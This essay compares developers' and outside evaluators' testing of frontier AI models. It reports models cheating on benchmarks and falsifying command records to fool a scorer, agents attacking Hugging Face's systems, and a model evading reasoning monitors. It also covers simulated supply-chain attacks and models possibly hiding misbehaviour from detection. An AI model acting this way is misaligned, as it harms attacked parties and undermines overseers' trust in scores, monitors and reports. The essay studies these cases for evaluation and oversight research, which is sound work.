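Scoring rules can matter a lot even when the set-up stays the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it treated the cheating:

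| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so the tasks are too long for it by METR's definition. If the evaluator excludes the attempts where it cheated, the model has solved 40 of 70 tasks, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%.

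None of these rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for something the task did not measure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on long-term trends and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own tests.

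The AI Security Institute (AISI) has people read the transcripts to try to keep cheating by models out of its published scores. It said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated successfully in the results it reported. This method catches only the cheating that those reviewers recognise.

### Telling bias from set-up

Measuring bias requires keeping everything the same except who runs the test. Oostrom's study comes fairly close. In AI, the developer and the outside evaluator would need to use the same model version, questions, software, computing budget and scoring rules. If their results still differed on average over many tests, bias would be a plausible explanation.

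None of the AI comparisons above does this. Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, more than twice the gap in the dispute over o3, even though the same tester produced both. A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's therefore does not necessarily reflect dishonesty.

But bias can also affect the choice of set-up. A company that has tried several could publish the best score to show off a model's ability, or the worst to suggest that the model isn't dangerous.

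### When the developer is right

Developers sometimes correct outsiders' tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that ARC Prize's set-up made the model Sol look much weaker than it was. The two settings kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize later used the same features in the Provider Adapter for Astra.

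OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument was still useful. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both set-ups on its leaderboard, clearly labelled. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability, OpenAI's correction would have shown that ARC Prize's test understated the danger.

OpenAI also found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real programming problems. In February 2026, it reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

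A company that does badly on a benchmark has a reason to discredit it, but anyone can check these faults because the problems are public. OpenAI had also helped select the 500 problems in 2024, so it was partly correcting its own work. Developers run such benchmarks constantly and can notice when a model keeps failing because a problem is faulty, while an evaluator with a few days of access might only record the failures.

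### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which they had to exploit a particular weakness in each program. Many of the tasks may have been impossible.

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outsiders' is 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The table compares the outsiders' findings with the conclusions in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day.

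| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% the internal model and 5% Sol |
| Motive | Cheating on the test, by looking for solutions and trying to satisfy the scorer | Mainly learning how the scorer worked so that they could trick it |
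| Role of training | Training had reinforced similar cheating | Outside the agreed scope |
| Role of safeguards | OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests | Outside the agreed scope |

The two accounts of the motive differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI named the search for solutions online as a main cause, but it also reported that most agents already had the right flag and kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. METR and Redwood emphasized this concern about the scorer and found that agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours. Both teams agree that the agents were wrong about the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

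The outside evaluators also documented attempts to falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small tests of the technique and seemed aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the agents' own words, unlike METR's report, though OpenAI's shorter summary quotes them many times.

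Forlini found that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR supplied some of this information, reporting that the instructions made it clear that agents should use only the intended weakness and would fail if they got the flag another way. This makes it harder to blame the agents' behaviour on vague instructions.

OpenAI's account explains the causes better. Its staff could examine earlier training and found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The outside evaluators had no chance to check either finding.

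OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so detecting this incident in hindsight is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

### How independent the two accounts were

The agreement between the two reports is less reassuring because both relied on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, and drew partly on their work for its own report. Only Hugging Face, which had published its own account on 29 July, could use evidence from the systems that the agents had attacked.

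OpenAI first gave the outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. The evaluators revised their report substantially as they received more data. With only the first set, they would have seen mostly the agents that OpenAI already suspected.

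The outsiders did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They thought it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, which may have made those agents seem more reasonable than they were.

METR has proposed that a full independent investigation also determine how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The August investigation lasted six days.

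OpenAI admitted things that made it look bad, including that its staff had seen early signs of the problem in May. That counts in its favour, but it is weak evidence about how openly developers report problems in general. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole affair secret.

The incident in the cyber tests run by AISI, the British institute, suggests that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

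### What OpenAI and the British institute found about Astra

OpenAI itself reported some unwelcome results about Astra. It gave the model its highest rating for cyber security risk, "Critical", which means that with the right tools Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating may also impress some customers. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes a result without that benefit, OpenAI's finding that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning when testers pushed it to.

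AISI reached a similar conclusion in a review that OpenAI included in Astra's system card. The Stack reported that AISI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The review confirmed a problem that OpenAI had already disclosed.

OpenAI and AISI disagree more about how Astra behaves. OpenAI's broader tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model". On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse switched off.

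Both findings could be right. Suppose Sol breaks the rules in 2% of ordinary tests and Astra in 1%, and simulations like AISI's make up 2% of all the tests. Sol then breaks the rules in about 2.1% of tests overall and Astra in about 1.6%. Astra looks safer on average even though it is more than four times as likely to misbehave in the simulations. (The rates for ordinary tests are invented.)

Part of the gap in AISI's results might also reflect differences in ability. A weaker model may start an attack and fail to complete it, so fewer completed attacks don't necessarily mean it was less willing to attack. But for a company whose software a model attacks, a more successful attacker is worse whatever the reason.

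OpenAI's reassuring average also calls for some caution because Astra is harder to monitor. In its June report on Sol, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Nothing in OpenAI's or AISI's findings shows that this explains Astra's better average, but a model that hides its bad behaviour better could produce the same results as one that behaves better.

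### What each side tests at all

In many areas, only one side has published tests, so there is nothing to compare. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. They also interviewed developers.

Developers' reports on social impacts were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more widely and rigorously. They can do much of this with black-box access, for example by asking a model the same medical question in several languages.

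Outsiders can't find out by questioning a model where its training data came from, how much energy its training used, or how the company treated the people who labelled harmful content. Only the developer has authoritative information about these. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

### Why none of this measures deterrence

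None of these AI comparisons shows whether expecting outside testing makes a developer more careful, because they all start after a model has been built or an accident has happened. They provide some evidence about the detection and reporting rates in the earlier formula for when care is worthwhile, but none about how many flaws the developer would have created if it had expected no outside test.

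Comparing companies that have outside evaluators with companies that don't would not answer the question either. Suppose 10% of the systems built by five careful developers have serious flaws, compared with 40% of those built by five careless ones. If only the careful developers invite evaluators, because they have less to fear, the systems that outsiders test will be far less likely to have serious flaws. Outside testing would look very effective even if it had not changed anyone's behaviour.

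Selection could also have the opposite effect and make outside testing look useless or even harmful, because government institutes concentrate on the most capable models, which may have more dangerous flaws.

Outsiders also have difficulty seeing how much care a developer took. METR's June report praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use, which had uncovered incidents. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that those monitors did not cover. METR's praise was accurate but limited, and the public learned about the gap in monitoring from OpenAI only after the accident.

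METR also warned readers not to treat its June evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on private information, though METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. A developer that expects an evaluation on these terms has less to fear than one that expects the evaluator to have full control over publication, so even a good study of today's evaluations might reveal little about the effect of stronger ones.

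To measure deterrence, researchers would have to choose at random which developers will face outside testing and tell them before they start building, as the Gujarat experiment did with factories and their auditors. Researchers would then compare how much care the two groups took and how many flaws they created. There are too few frontier developers for this to work well, and most could refuse to take part.

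Researchers could instead randomise within a company, for instance by telling it that outsiders will test the next model for cyber risks but not for biological ones. But the company might just move effort from biology to cyber. If the safety team in the earlier example, which began with 5 units on each, moved 2 units, cyber would have 7 and biology 3. The difference of 4 would look like a strong deterrent effect, although the company was taking no more care in total.

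Laws that require audits will not automatically provide better evidence. Illinois's audits will start for all large frontier developers at once, so researchers will have no similar unaudited group for comparison. They could still look for a change over time if companies started recording now how much they spend on safety work, how many planned tests they skip and how long they take to fix known flaws.
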